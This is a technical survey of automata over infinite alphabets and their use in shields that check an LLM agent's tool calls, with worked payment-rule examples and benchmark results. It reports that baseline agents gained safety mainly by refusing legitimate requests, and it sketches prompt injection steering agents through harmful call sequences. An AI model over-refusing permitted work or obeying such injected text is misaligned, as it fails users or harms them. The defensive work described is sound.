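# Automata and temporal logics over infinite alphabets, and their use in shields for tool calls

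## Tool calls as an infinite alphabet, and what a shield has to decide

Automata theory studies simple abstract machines that read a sequence of symbols one at a time and accept or reject the sequence. In the classical theory, the symbols come from a finite alphabet, such as the letters a to z. Temporal logics are used to write rules about sequences, such as "every request gets an answer". Both are mature, and both depend heavily on the alphabet being finite. Since the 1990s, a smaller body of work has examined how much of the theory still holds for infinite alphabets.

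Software agents built on large language models have made that question practical. Such an agent acts by calling tools. It writes a function name with arguments, such as pay(Ada, 300), and a surrounding program runs the function and returns the result to the model. A shield is a component between the agent and its environment that lets an action through, blocks it or replaces it, so that no run breaks a given formal rule. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced shields for hardware circuits, whose inputs and outputs are a handful of bits. But in a tool call, an amount can be any number and a payee any string, so a shield for payments has to handle values that nobody listed in advance.

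### A run as a data word

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), a shield for agents that follow company procedures, represents a call as a pair (t, a), where t is a tool from a finite list and a assigns values to its arguments. A series of such pairs is a data word, a sequence in which each position has a label from a finite set (here, the tool name) and one or more values from an infinite set (here, the arguments). *Graph Reachability and Pebble Automata over Infinite Alphabets* (2011) traces data words to Bouyer in 2002, and the first automata for infinite alphabets to Kaminski and Francez in 1994.

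A finite automaton that accepts exactly the words of length one needs a transition for every letter, as *Scoped MSO, Register Automata, and Expressions* (2026) points out, so an infinite alphabet makes the machine infinite too. To keep the machine finite, we give the values some structure and let the machine apply only certain tests to them, which depend on the kind of value. Payees are names, and the only useful test on two names is whether they are equal. Amounts are whole numbers, which can also be ordered and added. A set of values together with its allowed operations and comparisons is called a theory. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that takes a formula over one or more theories, such as "a is at most 500 and a + b is greater than 700", and decides whether any values make it true.

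Here is a short run of a payment agent, written as a data word:

confirm(Ada) · approve(400) · pay(Ada, 300) · revoke(Bo) · pay(Ada, 150)

The user produced three of these positions and the agent two. Tool results, such as an account balance, would add further positions.

A shield is one player in a game over such runs. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) gives a general definition of a shield as a function that takes the history so far and the agent's proposed choice and returns the choice that the environment will execute. A pre-shield gives the agent the set of permitted choices before the agent picks one. That set is a short list for a robot with four moves, but for payments it has to be a description, such as "any amount up to 120".

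The opposing player, which the literature calls the environment, controls everything except the shield's output, including what the user does, what the tools return and what the agent proposes. Treating the agent as part of the environment is the right assumption for security. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, a policy engine from Google, assume an attacker who can make the model propose any call, for example through text in a tool's output. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an instruction in an email or a web page can steer an agent through a harmful sequence of individually ordinary calls. In the run above, each payment to Ada is ordinary, but together they total 450, and only 400 was approved.

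### Synthesis on a finite alphabet

Classical shields use rules written in linear temporal logic (LTL). An LTL formula combines atomic propositions, which are true or false at each position of a run, using "and", "or", "not" and temporal operators. G φ means that φ holds now and at every later position, X φ that φ holds at the next position, F φ that φ holds eventually, and φ U ψ that φ holds until ψ does.

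*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses a hot-water tank as an example. The tank must neither run dry nor reach 100 litres, the inflow is at most 2 litres a second, and the valve must keep each new setting for three seconds. The method turns the LTL rule into an automaton with an error state and combines it with a coarse model of the tank to get a game graph of 602 states. It marks the error states as dangerous, then works backwards, adding every state from which the environment can force the game into a dangerous one whatever the shield does, until it finds no more. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review in *Communications of the ACM*, this takes time linear in the size of the graph.

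The unmarked states form the winning region, the set of states from which the shield can still enforce the rule whatever the environment does. If the starting state is in this region, the rule is realizable, meaning that some strategy satisfies it in every environment. Synthesis is the task of building that strategy. At run time, the shield allows an action if it leads to a state in the winning region and otherwise substitutes one that does. The tank's shield does not let the valve open above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add six litres. It is also permissive, meaning that it intervenes only when necessary.

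All of this goes through states and actions one by one, which is impractical for payments. Suppose a firm has 10,000 payees and allows payments of up to 500 dollars in steps of one cent. That makes 50,000 amounts and 500 million different pay calls. If the game must also keep track of which payees the user has revoked, it needs 2^10,000 states for that alone, so even an algorithm that runs in linear time in the size of the graph would take too long. Even if the game could be solved, the shield would not cover a 10,001st payee.

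LTL has the same limit. The formula G(revoke_Ada → G ¬pay_Ada) forbids payments to Ada once the user has revoked her, but every other payee needs a separate copy of the formula. Anand and colleagues do not rely on LTL alone, partly because its propositions cannot express numeric ranges or unbounded argument values. Their temporal formulas contain placeholders that the shield fills with concrete values during the run, and an SMT solver handles other constraints on arguments.

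### Five rules for a payment agent

Five rules serve as test cases from here on. The agent can call pay(p, a), which sends amount a to payee p, and promise(p), which tells p that a payment is coming. It can also call harmless tools, such as one that reads a balance. The user can issue confirm(p), revoke(p) and approve(s). Amounts are positive whole dollars. A blocked proposal counts as a call that did nothing, so a shield cannot postpone a deadline by blocking every proposal.

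| Rule | A run keeps the rule when | What a monitor must remember |
|---|---|---|
| Amount cap | every pay(p, a) has a ≤ 500 | nothing |
| Last confirmed payee | some confirm precedes every pay(p, a), and the latest one names p | one value |
| Revoked payee | no pay(p, a) comes anywhere after a revoke(p) | a set of names with no upper limit on its size |
| Approved total | for every payment, the sum paid since the latest approve(s), this payment included, is at most s; without an approval there is no payment | a running sum, and the approved amount |
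| Promised payment | at least one of the three calls after each promise(p) is a pay(p, a) | a deadline, with a name attached |

A monitor, in the right-hand column, is a program that reads the run step by step and reports when the run has broken a rule. Under these rules, revocation is permanent, even if a confirmation follows. A new approval replaces the old one and restarts the sum. Any amount fulfils a promise, even one dollar. Each promise expires after three calls, so at most three can be open at once, and this rule needs only a small, fixed amount of memory. The memory needed for Revoked payee has no such limit, because the user can keep revoking people indefinitely.

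All five are safety rules, meaning that if a run breaks one, the violation is already certain after finitely many steps. Promised payment is a safety rule only because it has a deadline. Without one, "the agent eventually pays" would be a liveness rule, which no finite run can violate because the payment could still come later. Even with the deadline, an agent can avoid paying without breaking the rule by stopping before the deadline. Anand and colleagues prevent this in their procedures by refusing the call that ends the session while a duty is open.

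### Detecting, foreseeing, replacing

What a shield has to decide splits into three tasks, and they get harder.

The easiest problem is detection, deciding whether the run has already broken a rule. The shield adds the proposed call to the history and checks the result before the call executes. Every value in that history is concrete, so the check can be almost any computation. Tiffany and colleagues build their policies on regular expressions for data words, which usually allow only equality tests on values so that questions about all possible runs stay decidable. Their engine only tests actual arguments against actual earlier results, so it can use ordinary Python functions. A refund policy can then require the agent to list the transactions first and to pay only a sender and an amount that appear in that list.

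A shield's second task is to look ahead, because a run that has broken no rule may already have no way to avoid breaking one. Suppose the user has revoked Ada and the agent then proposes promise(Ada). The promise itself violates no rule, but paying her would break revoked payee, and not paying her would break promised payment three calls later. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) defines a bad prefix as a finite run with no continuation that satisfies the rule, and this run becomes one when the promise is made. A monitor can easily miss that moment. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) keep a formula for what the rest of the run must still satisfy, and report a violation when it simplifies to "false". They note that the report is always correct but can come later than the first bad prefix.

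A shield has to do more than detect bad prefixes, because a prefix is not bad if the user could still act in a way that lets the agent meet the specification. Suppose the specification contains only the promised payment and approved total properties. The agent has promised Ada a payment, 400 dollars of the approval remain, and the agent proposes pay(Bo, 400). This payment would not create a bad prefix, because the user could approve more money in time. But if the user does nothing, Ada goes unpaid. The state after the payment is therefore outside the winning region, and a shield that looks ahead has to block the call.

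The same worst-case view can also make a shield too strict. When the revoked payee rule is in force, the user may revoke Ada right after any promise to her, so every promise is a losing move and a correct shield forbids them all. The problem is in the rules, and the sensible fix is to add an exception that cancels a promise when the user revokes the payee.

In replacement, the shield substitutes a permitted call for the bad one. For example, it could replace pay(Bo, 400) with pay(Bo, 399), which keeps a dollar back for Ada. With a finite alphabet, a shield could try the alternatives one by one, but with an infinite alphabet it has to compute a value. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) uses a solver for this. In one of its examples, the input is 5, the output must exceed both 2 and the input, and the agent proposes 4, which the solver replaces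 with 6. The solver can also find the permitted value closest to the proposal. However, the formal rule doesn't cover whether anybody wants to pay 399 dollars of a 400-dollar invoice. Perhaps for that reason, Anand and colleagues block the original call and send the repaired version back to the agent as advice instead of executing it.

### Sorting infinitely many calls into finitely many classes

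The usual way to apply finite methods to infinite data is a finite abstraction, also called a finite quotient, which sorts the infinitely many actions into finitely many classes and treats each class as a single action. The amount cap needs only two classes of payment, those up to 500 dollars and those above. The water tank's rule automaton already uses such an abstraction, distinguishing only levels below 1 litre, from 1 to 99, and above 99.

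In most shields, a person picks the classes. Xiao and colleagues note that both the events and the action records in their setting may form infinite alphabets, and fix a finite vocabulary V of predicates, such as "the amount is at most 42" or "this field equals the stored account". Each event becomes the set of predicates that hold of it, so the automaton's alphabet has 2^|V| letters. Counters outside the automaton keep the totals, and the automaton receives only the results of comparisons. This keeps the automaton finite and the checks fast, and it works well for detection. However, nothing in the automaton connects one comparison with the next, so it cannot be used to predict that a payment now will leave too little money for a later one.

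Hand-made classes can also be wrong for the rule. If payments are sorted into "under 100", "100 to 1,000" and "over 1,000", the cap of 500 falls inside the middle class, and the shield must either block legitimate payments of 200 or let through forbidden ones of 900. A proof about the finite model does not show that the sorting behind it is correct. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) states that its guarantees hold for finite models and that a system with continuous states or actions first needs a separate abstraction step.

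The alternative is to compute the classes from the rule itself. Rodríguez and colleagues start from LTL modulo theories, which replaces the plain propositions of LTL with comparisons in a theory, such as "amount is at most 500". In their running example, the environment picks an integer x in each turn and the system answers with an integer y. If x is below 10, the next y must be above 9; if x is 10 or more, the current y must not exceed x. The rule is realizable, since the system can always answer 10. Its comparisons are x < 10, y > 9 and y ≤ x. For each x, the method finds which combinations of truth values the system can produce by choosing y, and it groups together the values of x that allow the same combinations. The integers fall into three classes: 10 and above, exactly 9, and 8 and below. The number 9 is separate from the smaller integers because for every smaller x, some y is above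 x but not above 9, and for 9 there is no such y.

A person sorting the numbers by hand would probably have drawn only one line, at 10. One way of merging 9 with the smaller numbers keeps the shield correct but makes it override some harmless answers. With the full set of classes, an ordinary LTL synthesis tool can compute the winning region, and the solver turns each abstract answer back into a number. The method requires a theory in which a program can decide formulas of the form "there are values such that, for all other values, ...", such as the integers with order and addition.

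The comparisons in this logic relate values from the same turn, which is enough for the amount cap. The other four rules compare a payment with something earlier in the run. The obvious way to handle them is to store the earlier value outside the game and feed it back each turn as if the environment had just chosen it. This is harmless for detection, but for foresight it can make the shield refuse safe calls. Take the promised payment and approved total rules again, with 400 dollars left and no promise open. A shield that tracks the budget can safely allow a promise to Ada, because only its own payments can bring the budget down to zero and it can hold one dollar back. If the game instead treats the budget as a new number chosen by the environment each turn, it must allow for a zero on the next turn. Every promise is then a losing move in the game, so the shield refuses them all.

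## Symbolic automata: testing the arguments of one call

The amount cap is the only one of the five payment rules that can be tested on a single call. Symbolic automata are the standard model for such tests. They have finitely many states, like ordinary automata, but each transition carries a condition on the input instead of a single letter. According to D'Antoni and Veanes, in *The power of symbolic automata and transducers*, the study of these machines started with regular expressions, the patterns that programs use to search text. The common UTF-16 encoding has an alphabet of 65,536 characters, too many for classical automata to handle well. With conditions on the transitions, the alphabet can even be infinite.

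### Conditions instead of letters

The conditions come from an effective Boolean algebra, which consists of a set D of possible inputs, a set Ψ of predicates, and a function that assigns to each predicate φ the set ⟦φ⟧ of inputs that satisfy it. Ψ contains a predicate ⊥ that no input satisfies and a predicate ⊤ that every input satisfies. It is closed under "and", "or" and "not", which correspond to intersection, union and complement of the sets. "Effective" means that a program can form these combinations and decide whether a predicate is satisfiable, that is, whether at least one input satisfies it.

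Different kinds of argument need different algebras. For names, the equality algebra combines predicates such as "x is Ada" and "x is Bo", one for each name. For amounts, the interval algebra combines ranges such as "at least 100 and below 200". The most general example in D'Antoni and Veanes is the SMT algebra. Its predicates are all the quantifier-free formulas with one free variable, and an SMT solver decides which are satisfiable. For tool calls, the variable can stand for the whole call, with the tool name and the arguments as its fields. A predicate can then compare two arguments of the same call, for example to forbid a transfer from an account to itself.

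A symbolic finite automaton is a tuple (A, Q, q₀, F, Δ). A is an effective Boolean algebra, Q a finite set of states, q₀ the initial state, F the set of accepting states, and Δ a finite set of transitions (p, φ, q), each guarded by a predicate φ. The automaton can move from p to q on an input if that input satisfies φ, and it accepts a word if some sequence of moves on that word leads from q₀ to an accepting state. It is deterministic if, from any state, each input can lead to at most one state.

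The automaton for the amount cap has one accepting state, "ok", with a loop guarded by "not a payment above 500". No transition matches a payment above 500 dollars, so the automaton rejects any run that contains one.

### Comparing two caps

A monitor could do this much with an if-statement, but the automaton can also answer questions about all possible runs. Suppose a firm wants to replace the cap of 500 with one of 400, and asks whether every run that follows the new rule also follows the old one. Symbolic automata can answer this in the same way as ordinary automata, by complementing the old rule, intersecting the result with the new rule, and testing whether any run remains.

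To complement the automaton, we first make it complete, so that every state has a transition for every input. For the cap of 500, we add a state "broken", a transition to it with the guard "payment above 500", and a loop on it with the guard ⊤. We then swap the accepting and non-accepting states, and the resulting automaton accepts exactly the runs that break the rule.

The intersection automaton runs both automata side by side, so its states are pairs of states, one from each. Each pair of transitions becomes one transition whose guard is the conjunction of the two guards. Here, only a single call that satisfies both "not a payment above 400" and "a payment above 500" can lead to an accepting pair.

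The emptiness test uses the solver to check each guard and deletes the transitions whose guards are unsatisfiable. It then looks for a path to an accepting state. The solver finds that no call satisfies the conjunction above, so no path remains and the new cap implies the old one. When we test whether the old cap implies the new one, the guard becomes "a payment above 400 and at most 500". This is satisfiable, and the solver can supply a counterexample such as pay(Ada, 450).

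Complementation in this form needs a deterministic automaton, and automata built from regular expressions often aren't deterministic. Suppose a state has a transition with guard α to state 1 and another with guard β to state 2, and some inputs satisfy both guards. Determinisation replaces single states with sets of states the automaton could be in, so the new machine needs four transitions. It goes to {1, 2} on "α and β", to {1} on "α and not β", to {2} on "β and not α", and to the empty set on "neither". According to D'Antoni and Veanes, an automaton with n states and k different predicates can grow to 2^n states and 2^k predicates. Ordinary automata can also grow exponentially in states, but the growth in predicates is specific to symbolic automata.

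### Minterms: classes computed from the rule

The combinations of predicates that appear in determinisation are called minterms. A minterm of a finite set of k predicates is a satisfiable conjunction that contains, for each predicate, either the predicate or its negation. Every input satisfies exactly one minterm, so the minterms divide the infinite set of inputs into at most 2^k classes.

Suppose that, in addition to the amount cap, the agent may pay only the firm's own accounts, whose addresses begin with "FIRM-". The two rules use three predicates: "the call is a payment", "the call is a payment above 500", and "the call is a payment to an address beginning with FIRM-". Three of the eight combinations are impossible, because a call that isn't a payment can't satisfy the second or third predicate, so there are five minterms.

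| Minterm | Example | Amount cap | Address rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| not a payment | read_balance() | kept | kept |
| payment up to 500, firm's address | pay(FIRM-ada, 300) | kept | kept |
| payment up to 500, other address | pay(EXT-bo, 300) | kept | broken |
| payment above 500, firm's address | pay(FIRM-ada, 900) | broken | kept |
| payment above 500, other address | pay(EXT-bo, 900) | broken | broken |

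This is a finite abstraction, like the hand-made classes of the previous section, but nobody had to guess the boundaries. It is also exact, because two calls in the same minterm satisfy the same predicates of the rule. The automaton therefore has the same moves on both, and replacing one with the other anywhere in a run can't change the verdict. A class such as "100 to 1,000", with the cap in the middle, can't arise. In an example from D'Antoni and Veanes, the automaton's only predicates are "odd" and "positive", so swapping a 1 for a 3 in any input never changes whether it accepts. Relabeling each transition with the minterms that its guard allows produces an ordinary finite automaton that gives the right answer for every one of the infinitely many calls.

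The minterms are exact, but there can be more of them than a shield needs. A shield that only has to allow or block calls could merge the last three rows, since it blocks all of them. The minterms are also exact only for the rule that produced them, so they must be recomputed if a threshold changes.

The classical game from the previous section applies to the finite automaton. No class is empty, so the solver can always find an actual call in the class that the finite shield chooses. This holds as long as one player chooses the whole letter. If the environment chooses one part and the shield chooses the rest, the shield needs classes like those that Rodríguez and colleagues compute.

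### What the solver calls cost

With an infinite alphabet, each step may require a satisfiability check. D'Antoni and Veanes give the time to test emptiness as O(m · f(ℓ)), where m is the number of transitions, ℓ the size of the largest guard and f(ℓ) the time to decide whether a guard of that size is satisfiable. This bound does not depend on the size of the alphabet. Other problems involve a tradeoff between the number of checks and the size of the formulas checked. To find the smallest equivalent automaton, the symbolic version of Moore's algorithm takes O(mn · f(ℓ)), where n is the number of states. The symbolic version of Hopcroft's algorithm makes fewer checks on longer formulas and takes O(m log n · f(nℓ)). Hopcroft's algorithm is better on finite alphabets, but neither symbolic version is always faster in theory. D'Antoni and Veanes report that Hopcroft's does better in practice.

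How many of the 2^k combinations can be satisfied depends on the arguments. For example, ten thresholds on an amount give eleven ranges, not 1,024, because most combinations are contradictory. *Inferring Symbolic Automata* (Fisman, Frenkel and Zilles, 2021) shows that algebras built from intervals on an ordered set avoid the exponential growth in general. Checking satisfiability in these algebras takes linear time. If two deterministic automata have at most m₁ and m₂ transitions per state, their intersection has at most 2(m₁ + m₂) per state, whereas the general bound is m₁ · m₂. With 20 transitions per state in each automaton, the two bounds are 80 and 400.

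For strings, though, the number of minterms can grow exponentially with the number of patterns. With ten patterns of the form "the address contains an a", "the address contains a b", and so on, an address can match any subset and fail the rest, so all 1,024 minterms are satisfiable. Checking each minterm is also harder. The obvious way to decide whether some address matches several regular expressions at once is to multiply their automata, and ten patterns with ten states each can give 10^10 combined states. The problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that polynomial memory is enough but the known algorithms may need exponential time.

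*The Complexity of Satisfiability Checking for Symbolic Finite Automata* (Raya, 2023) shows that the automaton adds little to the complexity of checking satisfiability in the argument theory. If satisfiability in the theory is in a complexity class that contains NP, then checking whether the automaton accepts anything is in the same class. If satisfiability is solvable in polynomial time, the check on the automaton is in NP. The check is therefore in PSPACE when the guards are regular expressions.

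This computation is needed to analyse a rule, and a shield does most of it before the agent starts. At run time, checking a call against the cap and the address rule means comparing two integers and running one pattern match. The shield needs a solver only when some value is not yet fixed, as when it chooses a replacement call.

### Runs without an end

The automata so far read finite words. An agent that works as a permanent service produces an infinite run, and LTL describes such runs. The usual machine for them is the Büchi automaton, which accepts an infinite word if some run of the automaton on it visits accepting states infinitely often. *Symbolic Automata* (Veanes, Ball and colleagues, 2023) extends both LTL and Büchi automata to inputs from any effective Boolean algebra. The published version, *Symbolic Automata* (2025), comes with a proof in Lean of the main theorem about its construction.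 Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

The construction turns a formula into a decision tree without listing the minterms. Each internal node tests a predicate, and each leaf is a formula that the rest of the run must satisfy. In one example from Veanes and colleagues, the inputs are integers, and the rule is that every input is positive and the inputs stay even until one is divisible by 3. The tree first tests whether the current input is positive. If it isn't, the leaf is "false". If it is, the tree tests whether the input is divisible by 3, and if so, the leaf is "always positive". Otherwise, the tree tests whether the input is even. If it is, as with 8, the leaf is the original rule, and if not, the leaf is "false". The tree has only four leaves, although the three predicates have eight minterms.

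A rule in this form is easy to negate, because only its leaves have to be negated. According to Veanes and colleagues, the SMT solver Z3 uses the same principle for regular expressions with complement, which lets it postpone determinisation. Z3 also removes branches of the tree whose conditions contradict each other.

A monitor can use such a tree directly, walking down to a leaf at each call and keeping the formula there. The theory is meant for model checking, which means proving that a given system obeys a rule. Building a shield also requires solving a game.

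### Why the last confirmed payee does not fit

A symbolic automaton can remember that an event happened, so two states are enough to express "no payment before the first confirmation". No symbolic automaton can express the rule of the last confirmed payee, because that rule also requires remembering the payee's name.

The proof uses the swapping argument. Suppose some symbolic automaton accepted exactly the runs that keep the rule. It has finitely many guards, hence finitely many minterms, but there are infinitely many possible payees. So there must be two payees, say Ada and Bo, for whom confirm(Ada) and confirm(Bo) fall into the same minterm. The automaton then gives the same verdict on these two runs:

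confirm(Ada) · pay(Ada, 300)

confirm(Bo) · pay(Ada, 300)

The first keeps the rule and the second breaks it, so no such automaton exists. The same argument shows that no symbolic automaton can express the other three rules. For revoked payee, the two sequences are revoke(Bo) and revoke(Ada), each followed by a payment to Ada. For promised payment, the promise changes in the same way. For approved total, the two sequences begin with approvals of different sizes from the same minterm, and each ends with a payment of the larger sum. Symbolic automata can express only the amount cap and rules like the one on addresses.

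If the list of payees is fixed, the automaton can avoid this problem by having one state for each name, but the list leaves out every new payee.

D'Antoni and Veanes describe symbolic extended finite automata, in which a transition can read several calls at once, so its guard can require the payee in one call to equal the payee in the next. These automata are more expressive, but no algorithm can decide whether two of them accept the same words, or even whether they accept any word in common. A firm would therefore have no general method for checking whether two rules written this way contradict each other. They also cannot express the rule, because each transition reads a fixed number of calls, and any number of harmless calls may come between the confirmation and the payment.

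The rule requires storing a value, either inside the automaton, as in the register automata of the next section, or in the program around it.

### ContrAgent: values outside, an automaton over truth values

Xiao and colleagues take the second route in their system, ContrAgent. Besides its counters, ContrAgent has context keys, which are named slots outside the automaton that hold a value from one event to the next. It also has a predicate that tests whether an argument equals the value in a slot. If the program stores the payee at each confirm, the "last confirmed payee" property becomes an ordinary LTL formula requiring the argument to match the slot at every payment. The automaton receives only the result of each comparison, not the names.

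Before the run, ContrAgent checks its rules for conflicts. It treats comparisons as plain propositions and adds the arithmetic relations between them, for example that a count of at most 5 excludes a count above 7. This removes the combinations that are not minterms. But the relations only connect comparisons at one moment, so they don't cover, for example, that a slot keeps its name until the next confirmation.

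Xiao and colleagues tested the system on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks with explicit operating procedures. They used 40 tasks from each of its seven domains (a bank, a motor-vehicle office, healthcare, a hotel, a library, a university and an online market). Each task is labeled with whether the procedure permits the customer's goal. "Success" is the share of permitted goals that the agent completes, and "safety" is the share of forbidden goals that end in a block. The agent was Google's gemini-2.5-flash, and each result is a mean over three trials.

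| Condition | Success | Safety | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| model alone | 91% | 32% | none |
| procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| second model judging each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

Both baselines achieved their safety by refusing legitimate requests. On the tasks with ten or more constraints, the agent with the procedure in its prompt completed only 18% of the permitted goals. The safety gap was wider with a weaker model, gemini-2.5-flash-lite. Prompting gave 45% safety and ContrAgent still gave 98%, although ContrAgent's success fell to 68%. The check took a median of about a tenth of a millisecond per call with 38 to 65 rules loaded, which fits the expectation that tests on concrete values are fast.

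The 98% calls for caution, partly because two of the three authors, Xiao and Liu, belong to Sponsio Labs, the company behind the open-source runtime from which ContrAgent grew. The rules also came from the benchmark's own published procedures, so the experiment measures how well a shield enforces rules that somebody has already made precise. When Xiao and colleagues replayed the same rules over 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from other experiments with the benchmark, the rules caught about 75% of them, so the 98% does not mean that the rules cover everything. Giving the most influential predicate perfect information raised the 75% only to 75.4%, so Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to rules that the library lacks.

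### Asking a solver about each call

*Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) checks each call with an SMT solver, without an automaton. A person, with help from a language model, translates the company's policy into formulas over the arguments of a call and facts about the conversation. Before each call, a language model reads the conversation and fills in values for the variables that the tool's rule requires. The solver, Z3, then decides whether the policy, these values and the statement "this call is permitted" can all be true together. If they can, the call goes through. If not, the agent receives the conflicting conditions and may revise its plan up to three times.

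Winston and colleagues tested the checker on the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a written policy. The airline part has 50 tasks, 13 tools and a 1,242-word policy, and they ran each task four times with GPT-4.1 as the agent. The checker reduced the share of data-changing calls that were invalid from about half to 29%, but the agent also made fewer correct changes. Task success rose slightly, and consistency improved more. As the number of trials went from one to four, the share of tasks solved in every trial fell by 26% with the checker, compared with 40% without it.

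A solver that never errs can still leave a residue of 29%, because it checks only the values and formulas it is given. The model that extracts the values may misread the date of a booking, and then the proof is about a booking with a different date. The translation of the policy into formulas can also be wrong. Winston and colleagues tried four methods, and the fully automatic ones produced broken or incomplete formulas. A commercial tool from Amazon came closer, with about 600 lines, but it wrote the cancellation rule as "if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, cancellation is allowed". The formula did not forbid later cancellation, so for an older booking Z3 could set "allowed" to true, and the call went through. The final version needed manual repairs, some of which Winston and colleagues found by running the benchmark, so the results probably overstate somewhat how well the method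 works.

The checker allows a call if it finds one way the call could be legal, so every gap in the policy or the facts makes it more permissive. A stricter checker would allow a call only if there were no way it could be illegal. This would catch the cancellation mistake but would also block calls whenever a fact is missing.

Other systems have had the same difficulty with translation. *Soteria* (2026), a system for planning and enforcement, reports that formalising the policy took a few hours for each of three benchmarks, and that a later audit still found missing and wrongly encoded rules. *NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into gates for tool calls, measures violations with a hand-written set of rules separate from the gate's own, and even that set gained two rules after an audit. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026), from Amazon Web Services, addresses mistakes one level down, in the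 programs that turn policies in the authorization language Cedar into solver formulas. Such mistakes can silently invalidate an analysis and are hard to find by testing, so Amazon requires formal proofs for each new analysis.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tests a simpler gate on the same airline tasks. The gate checks each data-changing call against compiled rules and the current database.

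The gate in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* reads the facts from the database, so it needs no model to extract them. It refused 33 calls in 24 conversations, 14 of them cancellations that the policy did not allow. The success rate rose by 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.26), and the share of conversations with a wrongful change fell by 0.19 (0.08 to 0.30). The two experiments define a wrong call differently, so their figures can't be used to rank the methods. But they suggest that for a single call with known values, reliable facts matter more than a solver. The solver is more useful before the agent runs. Z3 would have shown that the policy permits cancelling a three-day-old booking with no other ground for cancellation, exposing the faulty rule before any customer could benefit from it.

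## Register automata: comparing arguments across calls

A register automaton is a finite automaton with a fixed number of registers, each of which can hold one value from the input. At each step it can compare the current value with the stored ones and overwrite a register. Kaminski and Francez introduced the model in 1994. It can only test values for equality, so it suits names better than amounts.

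### One register for the last confirmed payee

*Regular expressions for data words* (Libkin, Tan and Vrgoč, 2015) defines a register automaton with k registers as a tuple (Q, q₀, F, T), where Q is a finite set of states, q₀ the initial state, F the set of accepting states and T a finite set of transitions. Each transition has a label (here, a tool name), a condition on the current value and, optionally, a register in which to store that value. Conditions combine the tests "equals register x" and "differs from register x" using "and" and "or". All registers start empty, and any test on an empty register fails. A configuration consists of the current state and the contents of the registers, and the automaton stores nothing else.

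For the payment rules, we take the value at each position to be the payee and ignore the amount. Calls without a payee can carry a dummy value. The automaton for the last confirmed payee then needs one register, x, and two states, both accepting.

| State | Input | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody confirmed | confirm(p) | none | store p in x, go to "somebody confirmed" |
| somebody confirmed | confirm(p) | none | store p in x |
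| somebody confirmed | pay(p) | p equals x | none |
| either | any other call | none | none |

The automaton has no transition for a payment before the first confirmation, or for a payment to anyone but the name in x, so it rejects both. On the run confirm(Ada) · pay(Ada) · confirm(Bo) · pay(Ada), the second confirmation replaces Ada with Bo in the register, so the last payment fails. The automaton works for any payee, including one added after it was written.

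The promised payment rule needs three registers, because at most three promises can be open at once. The registers hold the names, and the states record how many calls remain for each. Both automata are deterministic, meaning each configuration allows at most one move on each input.

### The revoked payee

No deterministic register automaton can express the revoked payee rule. If one with k registers could, the user might revoke k + 1 different payees, and at least one of them, say Ada, would then be in no register. The automaton would make the same transition on a payment to Ada as on a payment to Zoe, whose name has not come up before, because neither name equals any stored value. It would therefore give both payments the same verdict, which must be wrong for one of them because the rule forbids only the payment to Ada.

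*Automata vs. Logics on Data Words*, by Benedikt, Ley and Puppis, calls a value from the run so far memorable if replacing it with a fresh value in some continuation of the run would change the verdict. Every deterministic automaton for a rule has to store the memorable values, and the smallest one stores nothing else. Only one name at a time is memorable under the last confirmed payee rule, while every revoked name is memorable under the revoked payee rule.

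A nondeterministic register automaton may have several possible moves on the same input, and it accepts a run if at least one sequence of moves ends in an accepting state. Such an automaton needs only one register to recognise the runs that break the revoked payee rule. It starts in the state "waiting", where it can ignore any call. At any revocation it can also store the name and move to the state "watching". There it ignores everything except a payment to the stored name, which takes it to an accepting state that it never leaves. On revoke(Ada) · revoke(Bo) · pay(Ada), storing Bo doesn't lead to the accepting state but storing Ada does, so the automaton accepts the run as a violation.

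To recognise the runs that keep the rule, we need a universal automaton, which accepts a run only if all sequences of moves succeed. It has the same states and the same register, with accepting and rejecting swapped. Demri and Lazić prove in *LTL with the Freeze Quantifier and Register Automata* that this swap turns any nondeterministic register automaton into a universal one for the complement, with the same number of registers, and vice versa.

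A nondeterministic register automaton can't accept exactly the runs in which the agent never pays a revoked payee, even if it may guess. In *Scoped MSO, Register Automata, and Expressions*, "guessing" means loading a register with a value that is neither the current input nor already in a register. An automaton that guesses could load Zoe's name at the start and check that nobody revokes her before the agent pays her. But suppose an automaton with k registers accepts a run in which k + 1 different people are revoked and then k + 1 different other people are paid. When the revocations end, the registers miss at least one revoked name and at least one name still to be paid. If we swap these two names in the rest of the run, the automaton still accepts, although the run now contains a payment to a revoked payee.

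A program that simulates the violation automaton has to follow all its possible moves at once, so it keeps one configuration for each revoked payee. This table grows during the run, like those of the monitors in the next section. Alternatively, the automaton can have registers that hold sets of values. A deterministic automaton for the revoked payee then needs only one register, which holds the set of revoked names. *Set Automata and Limits of Decidability of Two-Variable Logic on Data Words* (2026) surveys several automata of this kind and finds a new subclass for which the basic questions remain decidable.

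### Questions about all runs

Suppose somebody at the firm proposes dropping the revoked payee rule because the last confirmed payee rule already covers it. That reason is wrong if some run follows the last confirmed payee rule but breaks the revoked payee rule. To check, we run the automaton for the last confirmed payee and the violation automaton side by side, as we did for the two caps in the previous section, and test the combined automaton, which has two registers, x and y, for emptiness.

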